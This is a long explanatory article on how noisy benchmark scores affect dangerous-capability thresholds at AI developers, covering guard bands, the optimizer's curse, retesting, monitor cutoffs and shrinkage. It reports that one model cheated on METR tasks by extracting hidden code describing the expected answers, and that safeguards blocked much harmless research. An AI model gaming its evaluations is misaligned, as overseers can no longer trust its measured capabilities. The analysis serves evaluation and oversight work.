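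Astra exceeded three of the four thresholds, and OpenAI decided to treat it as High as a precaution. That count is weaker evidence than it looks because OpenAI suspects that two of the three tests are saturated, meaning too easy to separate strong models. OpenAI also accepts that laboratory studies with human participants could still change the conclusion. Of the other two results, the virology one is clear, with Astra about nine standard errors above the threshold. The ProtocolQA result is closer, with Astra 8.6 points below the threshold even when refusals are counted as successes, and a standard error of about 4.8 points. With a cost ratio of 19, the bar for that test would be 46.1%, and Astra would still be below it by less than a point.

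The thresholds are also estimates, with the 54% based on 19 scientists and the 36.4% on 12. Even if those 12 were a random sample of suitable experts, there would be a 7% chance (0.8¹²) that none of them reached the true 80th percentile. Error in the threshold adds to error in the score. If the 70% threshold in the invented example had a standard error of 4 points, the combined standard error would be √(3² + 4²) = 5 points, and the guard band would widen from 4.9 points to 8.2.

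The thresholds are even less firm at the Critical level, which concerns help for experts developing new threats. OpenAI uses four tests of biological prediction, all with provisional thresholds. Three of the thresholds draw on a survey of 14 outside experts, and the fourth on guidance from experts inside and outside the company. Astra scored below all four. On the test of predicting whether variants of a viral shell will assemble, it scored 0.528, almost the same as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI is also retiring an older test, partly because a variable name in the test environment revealed that each task had a single right answer.

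OpenAI's own staff interpret these results. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and leadership decides whether the safeguards are sufficient for release.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" and sets an alert threshold below each one, which a model should reach first. In 2025 Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for the first cyber level but not the level itself. It responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards. The gap between the threshold and the level works like a guard band, but it is mainly meant to allow for improvement between rounds of testing, and only secondarily for sampling error.

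### Astra and the Critical cyber level

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level in cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world critical systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached the critical level of cyber capability, based on preliminary evaluations and expert assessments. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI's framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place. Twenty-five days later,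 OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company now believed Astra met the threshold.

The benchmark scores could not have settled this. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine, but a perfect score doesn't show how much more Astra can do. OpenAI also suspected contamination. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published one, and exploited that instead. OpenAI then built a second test from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

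The most direct evidence came from experts who had Astra attack real software and supervised without helping. Astra broke out of a hardened browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this version of the browser lacked some of the protections in the official release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

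Irregular, an outside security laboratory, had more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges in finding and exploiting flaws, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. But Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, and neither model solved any of the seven hardest challenges. Seven failures are too few to show that either model can't solve such challenges, since the 95% Wilson interval for the success rate runs from 0% to 35%. A single success is enough to show that a model can do something, so OpenAI had good reason to give its own experts' findings more weight. No test can determine whether one browser and one operating system count as "many" systems. Expert judgement decided the classification in both August and September.

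### CB-1 and CB-2 at Anthropic

Anthropic has two capability levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for known weapons and CB-2 for new ones. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the company treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

For CB-2, Anthropic compared Opus 5.5 with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The two differed only modestly across Anthropic's tests, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. Anthropic believes these weaknesses limit Opus 5.5's ability to replace scarce human experts. Test results informed the decision, but it depended on Anthropic's judgement about which weaknesses matter.

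Comparing a new model with a well-understood one is a sensible way to use a noisy test. Like shrinkage, it draws on information about comparable models, but qualitatively, without calculating a weight. It also carries over any mistake in the judgement on the earlier model. In June, Anthropic had called its finding that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment" than for previous models, and it thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Such comparisons can also miss gradual progress. On the invented test, five successive releases that each gained 2 points would raise the score from 62% to 72% and cross the threshold, although each gain would be well within the range of chance (the standard error of the difference between two scores is 4.2 points).

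Anthropic resolved its doubts the other way in 2025. According to its *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, it could not rule out that the model gave enough help with weapons to need ASL-3, its third level of safeguards, so it released the model under those safeguards. The burden of proof can decide such cases. A "much less clear judgment" might mean a 2% chance that the model has crossed the threshold or a 40% chance. With a cost ratio of 19, a developer should accept a 2% chance but not a 40% chance.

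Anthropic has also revised its thresholds. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the threshold used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. Under version 3.3 of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, the test is whether a model could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updates to the thresholds for new weapons and for automated AI research among the changes since the previous report. Such revisions may be improvements, but they can move a model from one side of a threshold to the other without a new test. If the developer in the invented example raised a dangerous-capability threshold from 70% to 75%, the 72% model would go from just above it to just below it.

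According to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of part of an earlier Anthropic system card, the policy now relies less on yes-or-no capability thresholds and more on an overall assessment of risk. An overall assessment can include evidence that no single score captures, but it is harder for outsiders to check.

AI research is one area where Anthropic does cite a number. It says its internal measures do not show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of its development, and that external testing of Opus 5.5 was consistent with this. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates what AI models can do autonomously, did the testing with five tasks and ten business days of access to the model. METR looked at whether the model was dramatically speeding up research at Anthropic, but did not aim to verify compliance with any specific threshold. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi complained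 about an earlier release, writing that the autonomy tests were fully saturated and that the company was "going on vibes".

### Three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

A threshold could also be set in hours. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled person would need. Late in 2025, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The upper end of the interval is about 4.7 times the lower end. METR judged the model a low-risk step up from its predecessors.

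GPT-5.6 Sol was much harder to measure because it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In June, METR (2026) published three estimates that differ only in how they treat the cheating. Suppose a developer had set a dangerous-capability threshold at 80 hours, or two working weeks.

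| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval | Compared with an 80-hour threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | Whole interval below |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Estimate below, interval on both sides |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – | Estimate above |

A developer who relied on the estimates alone would clear the model in the first two cases, while one who required the whole interval to be below the threshold would clear it only in the first. With a threshold of 8 hours, neither rule would clear the model in any of the three cases. Each interval covers only the random error that remains once someone has decided how to score the cheating, so an 11.3-hour estimate with an upper limit of 40 hours looks far more reassuring than it should.

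None of the three treatments is clearly right. A model that copies the answer has not shown that it can do the task, so counting the attempt as a success overstates its skill. Counting it as a failure may understate its skill, because the model might have solved the task if it had been unable to cheat. Discarding the attempts avoids both problems but leaves no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. METR would need tasks that the model can't cheat on, since more attempts under the same conditions would not help much.

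METR did not consider any of the figures robust, so it relied on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It concluded that Sol was not far beyond the state of the art and did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. This inference is reasonable given what was known about earlier models. However, a threshold matters most when a model breaks from the trend, and the inference would be weakest in that case.

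### What the EU code asks for

The European Commission published the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models in July 2025 as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies to the most advanced models. Developers who sign it define measurable risk tiers by model capabilities, including at least one that the model has not reached.

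Signatories must also add a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must suit the risk and allow for uncertainty about the risk's sources, such as capability gains after the test. It must also allow for limits in the assessment, including weak elicitation and how accurate similar assessments have been, and for the chance that safeguards fail or someone gets around them. The developer explains the margin in a report to the EU's AI Office.

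The code sets no confidence level, cost ratio or formula, so two developers could choose very different margins for the same result. But it calls for more than a guard band for random error. If weak elicitation hid 2 points of a model's ability on the invented test and later improvements typically added 3, a developer who allowed for both would lower the dangerous-capability bar from 65.1% to 60.1%. A model with a true score of 60%, the average for the comparable group, would then score too high to pass about half the time.

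### What independent reviewers find missing

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a study from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost none of the companies had set a quantitative limit on the risk they would tolerate, or a capability threshold at which they would pause development. The missing risk limit matters most for noisy scores. Unless a company states α, the probability of a false release it will accept, outsiders can't tell whether its margin is too small or needlessly large.

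The evidence behind the thresholds is also thin. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found that only Anthropic, out of seven developers, had reported a controlled trial of whether its model helps people plan a biological attack. The trial compared groups of 8 to 10 people who had either the internet alone or the internet and Claude with its safeguards removed. Such a trial measures the danger much more directly than a quiz does, but with nine people in each group, the 95% interval for the difference between the averages extends about 0.9 of an individual's standard deviation in each direction, so the trial could easily miss a moderate effect. Both reviews date from 2025 and do not cover later revisions of the frameworks.

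Outside evaluators also have limited independence. OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR reports that this did not change its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

### Classifying a model as a precaution

The cost rule supports precaution whenever a false release is much worse than a false hold. In Astra's case, OpenAI later concluded that the early warning had been right. If it had waited until September for firmer evidence, it would have spent another 25 days working on the model under weaker controls.

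A cautious policy can still restrict many safer models needlessly. Suppose a developer evaluates 1,000 models from the comparable group in the running example, whose true scores average 60% with a standard deviation of 6 points. About 48 of them truly exceed a dangerous-capability threshold of 70%. A developer who sets the bar at 70% would release 12 of those 48 without extra safeguards and needlessly restrict 33 safer models. One who restricts every model whose danger it cannot rule out with 95% confidence, which puts the bar at 65.1%, would release only 1 of the 48 without extra safeguards but needlessly restrict 177 safer models. The lower bar adds about 13 false holds for each false release it prevents. That tradeoff is worthwhile if a false release is 19 times as bad as a false hold, but not if it is only 5 times as bad.

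Much of this burden falls on users. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work and long tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. Anthropic chose a temporarily wider margin against attempts to get around Opus 5.5's cyber safeguards while it worked to reduce false alarms. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also cut the number of biology requests it blocked on that model by about 85% to reduce false alarms, while still barring work such as virology and toxicology. A cut that large suggests that the original safeguards had stopped a good deal of harmless research, though it does not show how much.

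Precaution can also replace measurement. A model gets the same safeguards whether the developer has shown that it is dangerous or has failed to show that it is safe, so the developer has less reason to find out whether it is dangerous. OpenAI did find out for Astra's cyber capabilities, using new benchmarks and weeks of expert testing. In biology, the High classification still relies partly on tests that OpenAI suspects are saturated. This does little harm at the High level, where the safeguards are in place anyway, but it leaves OpenAI with a poor idea of how far the model is from Critical.

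## How choosing by noisy scores magnifies their errors

The bars in the earlier sections are for a developer who tests one model once and fixes the bar beforehand. In practice a developer may train several versions and release the one that scores best, repeat a disappointing test, adjust a cutoff until it fits past cases, or calculate a rate of progress from two scores. In each case the developer follows a *plug-in rule*, which means treating the estimates as the true values and picking whatever looks best. An error of 3 points in each score can then become a much larger error in the result.

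### Picking the best of several candidates

Suppose a developer sets a deployment threshold of 70% and tests ten checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved at different stages of training. All ten have a true score of 68%, but each observed score has a random error of about 3 points. The developer picks the checkpoint with the highest observed score. That score averages 72.6% and reaches 70% about 95% of the time, even though none of the checkpoints has a true score that meets the threshold.

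This effect is the *optimizer's curse*, named in a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. It also occurs when the candidates differ. Let w be the candidate with the highest observed score and b the one with the highest true score. By definition x_w is at least as large as x_b in every test, so the same holds for their averages over many repetitions:

E[x_w] ≥ E[x_b] = θ_b ≥ E[θ_w]

The equality holds because b is the same candidate every time, so its errors average to zero. The last step holds because no candidate has a higher true score than b. So on average, the winner's observed score is at least as high as its true score, and strictly higher whenever noise can change the winner.

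For equally good candidates with independent normal errors, the average overstatement is 0.56 standard errors with two candidates (1.7 points on the invented test), 0.85 with three (2.5 points), 1.16 with five (3.5 points), 1.54 with ten (4.6 points) and 2.51 with a hundred (7.5 points). The overstatement grows fastest over the first few candidates.

The overstatement shrinks as the true scores move apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to*, a notice that fixes a simulation error in the original paper, give the averages for three candidates at equal intervals. The original had put the overstatement at an interval of one standard error at 0.22, less than half the correct value. Converted to the invented test, the corrected figures are:

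| Interval between true scores | Average overstatement of the winner | Chance of picking the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 points | 33% |
| 3 points | 1.6 points | 73% |
| 6 points | 0.6 points | 92% |
| 9 points | 0.2 points | 98% |

The winner's score can be greatly overstated even when the pick is a good one. If the three candidates are equally good, the developer loses nothing by choosing among them at random. The harm comes later, when the developer compares the winner's inflated score with a threshold. If the candidates' true scores are spaced 3 points apart, the developer also picks an inferior candidate 27% of the time, and so loses at least 0.8 points on average. A Bayesian correction, covered in the next section, lowers the winner's estimate but does not always change which candidate wins.

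The 4.6-point figure assumes that the checkpoints' errors are independent, but they are correlated because all ten checkpoints answer the same 233 questions. If those questions happen to be easy, all ten scores rise together, which gives no checkpoint an advantage over the others. A correlation of ρ between the errors multiplies the overstatement by √(1−ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce it from 4.6 points to 3.3.

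An evaluator who tests for a dangerous capability with ten prompting methods and reports the highest score overstates the model's ability, which errs on the side of caution. A developer who trains ten safer versions and releases the one with the lowest score understates its ability. If all ten versions had a true score of 72%, the lowest observed score would average 67.4%, which is below the 70% limit even though the true score is above it.

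### How large the effect is on public leaderboards

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimated how much the winner's score is overstated on 14 public benchmarks. Their method, RULER, repeatedly re-ranks the entries using existing results. For SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 software repair tasks, they had results for 173 entries. RULER draws 268 tasks at random, with repeats allowed, ranks all the entries on those tasks, and records how far the winner's score on the draw exceeds its score on all 500. It averages this excess over 5,000 draws and multiplies the average by √(268/500), because a smaller set of tasks is noisier than the full benchmark.

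Fewer than 500 tasks are drawn because the ordinary method, which redraws the full number, treats small gaps in the original scores of nearly tied entries as real. With fewer tasks, noise outweighs those gaps and reproduces the close contest. Each draw also keeps all the entries' results on a task together, so the method allows for errors they share.

Two entries tied for first place on SWE-bench Verified at 79.2%, and RULER lowered both to 78.3%. A developer with a threshold of 79% would have passed them on the raw score and failed them on the adjusted one. The 0.9-point correction is larger than 7 of the 13 improvements in the benchmark's top score during 2025. The order of the leaders is also uncertain, since the two tied entries came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the redrawn contests and the third entry came first in 26.4%.

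If all 173 entries were equally good and had independent errors, the overstatement would be about 4.9 points. The estimate is far smaller because most entries had little chance of winning and all of them attempted the same tasks, so their errors were not independent.

Across the 14 benchmarks, the correction for first place ranged from 0.09 points on WildBench (988 tasks) to 3.86 points on the instruction-following part of LiveBench (50 tasks). It exceeded 1 point on seven benchmarks.

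To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark's tasks in half at random, chose the winner on one half and scored it on the other. The winner's score on the first half was off by 2.38 points on average across the benchmarks, and the correction reduced this to 0.73. Halving a benchmark multiplies the bias by about 1.4, so 2.38 overstates the bias on the published leaderboards. In a simulation based on SWE-bench Verified, where the true scores were known, the correction cut the average overstatement from 1.41 points to 0.21. The winner's typical total error fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, so most of the uncertainty about any particular winner remains.

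RULER accounts only for chance in which tasks were selected. It does not measure how much scores would vary if the models answered again, and it cannot detect contamination or a developer who submits many versions and publishes one. It may also overcorrect when the gaps between models are about as large as the noise.

### Testing until a model passes

A single model can produce the same error if the developer tests it repeatedly. Suppose its true score is 66% and the bar is 70%. It needs a lucky error of 4 points, or 1.33 standard errors, which happens about 9% of the time. If the developer runs five independent tests and stops at the first pass, the chance of a pass is

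1 − (1 − 0.091)⁵ = 38%

With ten tests, the chance rises to 62%. For a dangerous capability, a model with a true score of 74% has the same 38% chance of scoring below 70% at least once in five tests.

The tests are independent only if each uses new questions. Rerunning the same questions keeps the data noise fixed and redraws only the prediction noise. Reusing questions therefore gives little protection. If data noise makes up a third of the variance, as in Miller's example, the 66% model has about a 31% chance of passing at least one of five runs.

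A developer can retest a model many times without intending to cheat. After a failure, an engineer may find and fix a broken tool or a bad time limit, then run the test again. Each repair may be justified, but if nobody looks as hard for faults after a pass, the developer is more likely to retest an unlucky failure than a lucky pass.

The simplest protection is to keep all valid results and average them. The average of five independent tests has a standard error of 1.3 points, so the 66% model has only a 0.14% chance of reaching 70% and being falsely released. If the developer keeps only the best of the five results, that chance is 38%. If a rule allows five separate tries, each try needs a bar of 77.0% instead of 74.9% to hold the overall chance of passing a model at exactly 70% to 5%.

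### Tuning the cutoff itself

Developers also apply cutoffs to scores for individual outputs. For example, a monitor may estimate the probability that each response is harmful and block responses that score above a cutoff. To choose the cutoff, the developer tries many values on labelled examples and keeps the one that classifies the most examples correctly. As when choosing among models, the developer is picking the best of many candidates by a noisy score.

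An extreme case shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the monitor's scores are worthless, and the developer has 10 harmful and 10 harmless examples. If h harmful and l harmless examples lie above a cutoff, the share classified correctly is

½ + (h − l)/20

The examples are in random order, so on new data every cutoff is right half the time. But the developer picks the cutoff with the largest h − l, which averages 2.34 over all possible orders. The worthless monitor therefore appears to be 62% accurate, or 54% with 200 examples. Medical researchers face the same problem when they choose a diagnostic test's cutoff and report its accuracy using the same patients.

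A cutoff fitted to few examples can also perform worse than one fixed in advance. Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Just Ask Jev*. As a monitor, they used Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, to estimate whether other models' outputs showed failures such as deception or following an instruction hidden in a document. The monitor flagged an output when the probability exceeded a cutoff. They measured performance by F1, which is high only if the monitor catches most failures and most of the outputs it flags are failures.

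Across 31 benchmarks, the median F1 was 0.706 with the default cutoff of 0.5. It rose to 0.822 when Guo and colleagues chose the cutoff on half of the items and applied it to the other half. Nearly all the gain came from benchmarks with unvalidated labels, especially a few where Jev ranked the outputs well but gave them all low probabilities. On a test of hijacked instructions, for example, a fitted cutoff raised F1 from 0.095 to 0.928. On benchmarks with validated labels, the median fell from 0.721 with the default to 0.694 with the fitted cutoff, and a cutoff fitted to only ten labels lowered F1 by 0.025. F1 fell much more on the privacy test ConfAIde, from 0.706 to 0.550. ConfAIde has only 18 failures among its 98 items, or about nine in each half.

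Fitting a cutoff therefore helps when the default is badly wrong, but can do harm when the default is roughly right. Guo and colleagues recommend fitting the cutoff on ten labels, but their validated results support that advice only for a developer who already has reason to think the default flags too little.

They also measured how much a wider search exaggerates performance. For each benchmark they tried 15 to 40 ways of wording the questions and combining the answers, and judged each by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure receives a higher score than a randomly chosen non-failure. The best method's apparent advantage was inflated by 0.13 on two benchmarks with fewer than 45 items. On the 16 benchmarks with at least 150 items and a reasonable balance of labels, the median inflation was 0.008. Even inflation that small can exceed the real improvement. Tailoring the questions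 to each benchmark improved AUROC by a median of 0.006 over a generic question, while choosing and scoring them on the same items would have exaggerated the result by 0.008.

### Dividing one estimate by another

Some proposed thresholds apply to a quantity that the evaluator calculates from several scores. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, propose one for automated AI research. An AI company would cross it if its models improved at least five times as fast as a baseline trend over at least three months. The measure is a capabilities index that combines many benchmarks, and the rate of improvement is

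r = (new score − old score) / (time between the releases)

Both steps in this calculation magnify noise. Subtracting one large score from another leaves a small difference that contains the errors of both. Dividing by a short interval then turns a small error in that difference into a large error in the annual rate.

Anterola and colleagues applied the rule to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April 2026. They took the baseline from two earlier Claude models, which scored 122 and 138 and came out 357 days apart, a rate of 16.4 points a year. Mythos Preview scored 161. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, scored 152 and came out 61 days earlier, which gives a rate of 53.9 points a year, or 3.29 times the baseline. But the rule requires a gap of at least three months, so the proper comparison is with Opus 4.5, which scored 145 and came out 134 days before Mythos Preview. That gives 2.66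 times the baseline. Both results are below the limit of five times the baseline.

The scores came from a chart in a PDF, so they are somewhat imprecise even before any error in the index itself. The table shows what an error of 2 points in the gain would do:

| Comparison | Measured gain | Multiple of the baseline | If the true gain is 2 points smaller | If it is 2 points larger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
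| With Opus 4.6, 61 days earlier | 9 points | 3.29 | 2.56 | 4.02 |
| With Opus 4.5, 134 days earlier | 16 points | 2.66 | 2.33 | 3.00 |

A 2-point error is just over 1% of a score of 161, but it changes the result of the 61-day comparison by 22%. If the releases were only 30 days apart, the same error would change the result by 1.5 times the baseline.

The baseline is also a difference between two noisy scores. Suppose, for illustration, that each score had a standard error of 2 points and that the measured gains were the true ones. The 61-day comparison would then wrongly show a crossing about one time in ten, and the 134-day comparison about one time in a hundred. The three-month minimum therefore helps protect against noise. A developer who set it aside because releases had become more frequent would lose most of that protection. The proposal instead compares a new model with an older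 predecessor when releases come close together.

Tests of biological risk also use ratios. In attack-planning trials like the one described earlier, Anthropic treats it as a warning sign if Claude's help doubles people's scores. Anterola and colleagues report ratios of 1.82 for Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 for Opus 4.5, both without confidence intervals. If the average score in each group had a standard error of 10%, the interval around 1.97 would run from about 1.4 to 2.5. The true ratio could then be clearly below 2 or well above it.

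### Policies that can go wrong without limit

The danger is greatest when choosing how much to do requires dividing by an uncertain effect. Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and Wolf (2026) prove in *Optimal Policy With Noisy Sufficient Statistics* that plug-in rules for such decisions can have infinite expected loss. They apply this result to monetary policy, where a central bank decides how far to change interest rates.

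Suppose the bank wants to lower inflation by y points, and each point on the interest rate truly lowers it by θ. The bank has only an estimate X of this effect, with standard error σ. The plug-in rule treats X as the truth and raises the rate by

a = y/X

If X is close to zero, the rule produces an enormous change. With normal errors, values near zero are always possible, and the squared loss grows so fast as X approaches zero that its average is infinite.

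The alternative that Montiel Olea and colleagues recommend is a *cautious rule*, which minimises expected squared loss while treating every possible effect as equally likely beforehand. With one target and one instrument, the bank's uncertainty about θ is then normal, with mean X and standard deviation σ. The expected loss is y² − 2yXa + (X² + σ²)a², which is smallest at

a = yX/(X² + σ²)

This is the plug-in action multiplied by X²/(X² + σ²). That factor is close to 1 when the estimate is precise, so the two rules nearly agree. If the estimate is close to zero, so is the factor, and the bank does little.

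Say the bank wants to lower inflation by 1 point, each point it adds to rates truly lowers inflation by 0.5 points, and the estimate of that effect has a standard error of 0.25. If the estimate is exactly right, the plug-in rule raises rates by 2 points and hits the target, while the cautious rule raises them by 1.6 points and lowers inflation by 0.8. If the estimate comes out at 0.1, which is unlucky but not extraordinary, the plug-in rule raises rates by 10 points and lowers inflation by 5, which is 4 points more than the bank wanted. The cautious rule raises rates by 1.4 points and lowers inflation by 0.7.

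With several targets, such as unemployment and inflation over many months, the choice with the best worst-case guarantee is to do nothing, whatever the data show. This is because the policy's true effects may be so poorly matched to the targets that any response to the estimates adds only noise. Montiel Olea and colleagues do not recommend doing nothing, because it wastes any good evidence. With one instrument, they calculate that the cautious rule's worst-case loss is at most 10.4% above the best achievable. They also advise using estimates with little bias, even if these are noisy, because caution protects against noise but not against bias.

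The infinite loss does not apply to an ordinary release decision. If a developer must either release or hold a model, the loss can be no greater than that from the worse mistake, however noisy the score. The result would apply to a developer who had to decide how many hours of extra safety testing to require, and divided the desired reduction in risk by an estimated reduction per hour. An estimate near zero would then produce an absurdly large number of hours.

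### When noise does little damage

Choosing by noisy scores sometimes causes only small errors. The leaderboard study included two customer-service benchmarks, Tau2 Retail and Tau2 Telecom, each with 114 tasks and seven models. RULER lowered the winning score by 2.2 points on Retail, where five models were too close to tell apart, but by only 0.2 points on Telecom, where one model was clearly ahead. Telecom's leader also scored 98%, and random error is smaller near 100%.

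A slightly misplaced bar also does little harm, because it changes the decision only for models that were close calls anyway. For example, the bar for a minimum-quality threshold is 74.9% when a false release is 19 times as bad as a false hold. If the developer sets it half a point too low, releasing the worst-affected models has an expected loss only 0.4 false holds greater than holding them. If the bar is 3 points too low, the difference rises to 4.2 false holds, so the loss grows faster than the error in the bar.

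Other mistakes can matter more than noise. In *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions*, Chan, Han and colleagues (2026) studied systems that flag people for help, such as patients who may have sepsis, when staff can help only a limited number. In a simulation based on data from eight hospitals, commonly used thresholds lost up to 40% of the benefit that the best threshold achieved. The loss arose not from noise but because the thresholds were chosen for accurate prediction, without considering how many patients the staff could treat or how often anyone acted on an alert.

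In one of their examples, each of 100 people has a 0.1 probability of asking for help, or 0.6 if the system flags them. Flagging the 40 people with the highest scores produces 30 requests on average. If there are 40 places, ten stay empty, so the system should flag 60 people. If there are only ten places, the system should flag 30, because extra requests from people with lower scores crowd out those who would benefit more. The ranking is perfect in both cases, so better measurement would not improve a fixed cutoff of 40. A developer whose staff review flagged outputs has a similar problem, and should decide what the cutoff is for before deciding how precisely to estimate it.

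### Fresh questions, split samples and tested rules

The most direct remedy for the optimizer's curse is to score the winner again on new questions. Developers use the first score to choose a candidate and the second to decide whether to release it. The winner's luck on the first test has no effect on the second, so the new score is unbiased. With the ten checkpoints whose true score is 68%, the highest first score reaches 70% about 95% of the time, but the chosen checkpoint reaches 70% on the second test only 25% of the time. If the bar is 74.9%, those chances fall to 10% and 1%.

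The developer has to discard the first score, because averaging it with the second would still overstate the winner by 2.3 points. The fresh test also works only once. If the winner fails and the developer tries the runner-up and then the next candidate on the same questions, the fresh test becomes another search for a lucky result.

If new questions are scarce, the developer can split the existing ones. Choosing on 117 of the 233 questions and scoring on the other 116 removes the selection bias, but it raises the standard error of the final score from 3 points to 4.3. At a cost ratio of 19, the guard band then grows from 4.9 points to 7.0, so a larger number of adequate models will fail.

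Repeating the split many times makes better use of the questions. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) does this in SIREN, a method for developers who search for the best prompt or program around a model. Once the search has ended and the shortlist is fixed, SIREN randomly divides questions that played no part in the search. It uses one part to weight the candidates and the other to score them. It then averages the weighted scores over many splits and calculates an interval that allows for uncertainty in both steps. In tests on MMLU-Pro, a general-knowledge benchmark, reporting results this way changed some conclusions about whether a tuned system had beaten the default.

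SIREN's estimate is not always the one a developer needs for a release decision. In the main experiments, a candidate's weight is proportional to e raised to its score, with scores between 0 and 1. Two candidates scoring 72% and 62% would receive weights of 52% and 48%, so the estimate would be close to their average. A developer who intends to release only the first would need a setting that puts nearly all the weight on the top candidate. Zhang and colleagues offer such a setting, but their proof requires the weights to change smoothly with the scores, and giving all the weight to the top candidate does not meet that condition without further assumptions.

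A third remedy is to treat each possible rule as a hypothesis and adopt only rules that pass a statistical test. Cho and Sun (2026) do this in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* for a system in which one AI model writes an answer, a second scores it, and the first may revise it several times. The organisation must choose the minimum score for releasing an answer without human review and how many attempts to allow. A high minimum score is not necessarily safe, because raising it may not reduce errors among the released answers.

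Human experts check a sample of the answers that each rule would release. Suppose the organisation tolerates an error rate of α, and the experts find B errors among R released answers. The test asks how likely it is that a rule with an error rate of exactly α would do at least this well:

p = P(Binomial(R, α) ≤ B)

A small p is evidence that the rule's true error rate is below α. With a 5% tolerance, 59 answers without an error are enough to approve a single rule at 95% confidence, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. Testing ten rules creates ten chances to approve a bad one, so Cho and Sun use the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence as the number of rules grows. With ten equally weighted rules, the first approval would take 104 answers without an error. The organisation then picks the approved rule that automates the most work. Because the correction covers all the candidates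 at once, this choice does not weaken the guarantee.

In a trial on questions about financial reports, the share of work that this method automated rose from 2.5% to 24.2% as experts checked more answers. Errors among the released answers stayed near 1.2%, against a tolerance of 5%. Simpler rules that relied on consistently high scores from the second model either exceeded the tolerance or automated at most 1.3% of the work. The method needs expert labels for the answers it would release, and its guarantee no longer holds if the organisation changes either model. The gap between 1.2% and 5% suggests that some rules with acceptable error rates were not approved because the experts had not yet checked enough answers.

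## Shrinkage estimators and how they work

Fresh questions and split samples correct a winner's inflated score, but they require more testing or make the final score noisier. Shrinkage needs no new questions. It pulls the estimate toward the average of comparable models, and it moves a noisy score further than a precise one.

### The normal model

Suppose the true scores of comparable models follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation τ, and the test adds a normal error with standard deviation σ. In the running example, m is 60, τ is 6 and σ is 3. After the test, a true score θ is plausible if many comparable models have true scores near θ and a model at θ would often score x. Bayes' rule multiplies these two considerations:

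exp(−(θ − m)²/2τ²) × exp(−(x − θ)²/2σ²)

The exponents add up to a quadratic in θ, so the developer's uncertainty after the test is again a normal distribution. Completing the square gives its mean:

(m/τ² + x/σ²) / (1/τ² + 1/σ²)

This is an average of m and x, each weighted by the inverse of its variance. Multiplying the top and bottom by τ²σ² and rearranging gives the usual form:

estimate = m + w(x − m), where w = τ²/(τ² + σ²)

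The *shrinkage weight* w is the share of the observed deviation from the target that the estimate keeps. The remaining variance is wσ².

In the example, w = 36/(36 + 9) = 0.8. The model scored 12 points above the target and keeps 9.6 of them, so the estimate is 69.6%. The remaining variance is 7.2, a standard deviation of 2.7 points instead of 3. A longer test leaves less to correct:

| Questions | Standard error | Weight | Estimate for a score of 72% |
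|---|---|---|---|
| 58 | 6 points | 0.50 | 66.0% |
| 233 | 3 points | 0.80 | 69.6% |
| 932 | 1.5 points | 0.94 | 71.3% |
| 2,100 | 1 point | 0.97 | 71.7% |

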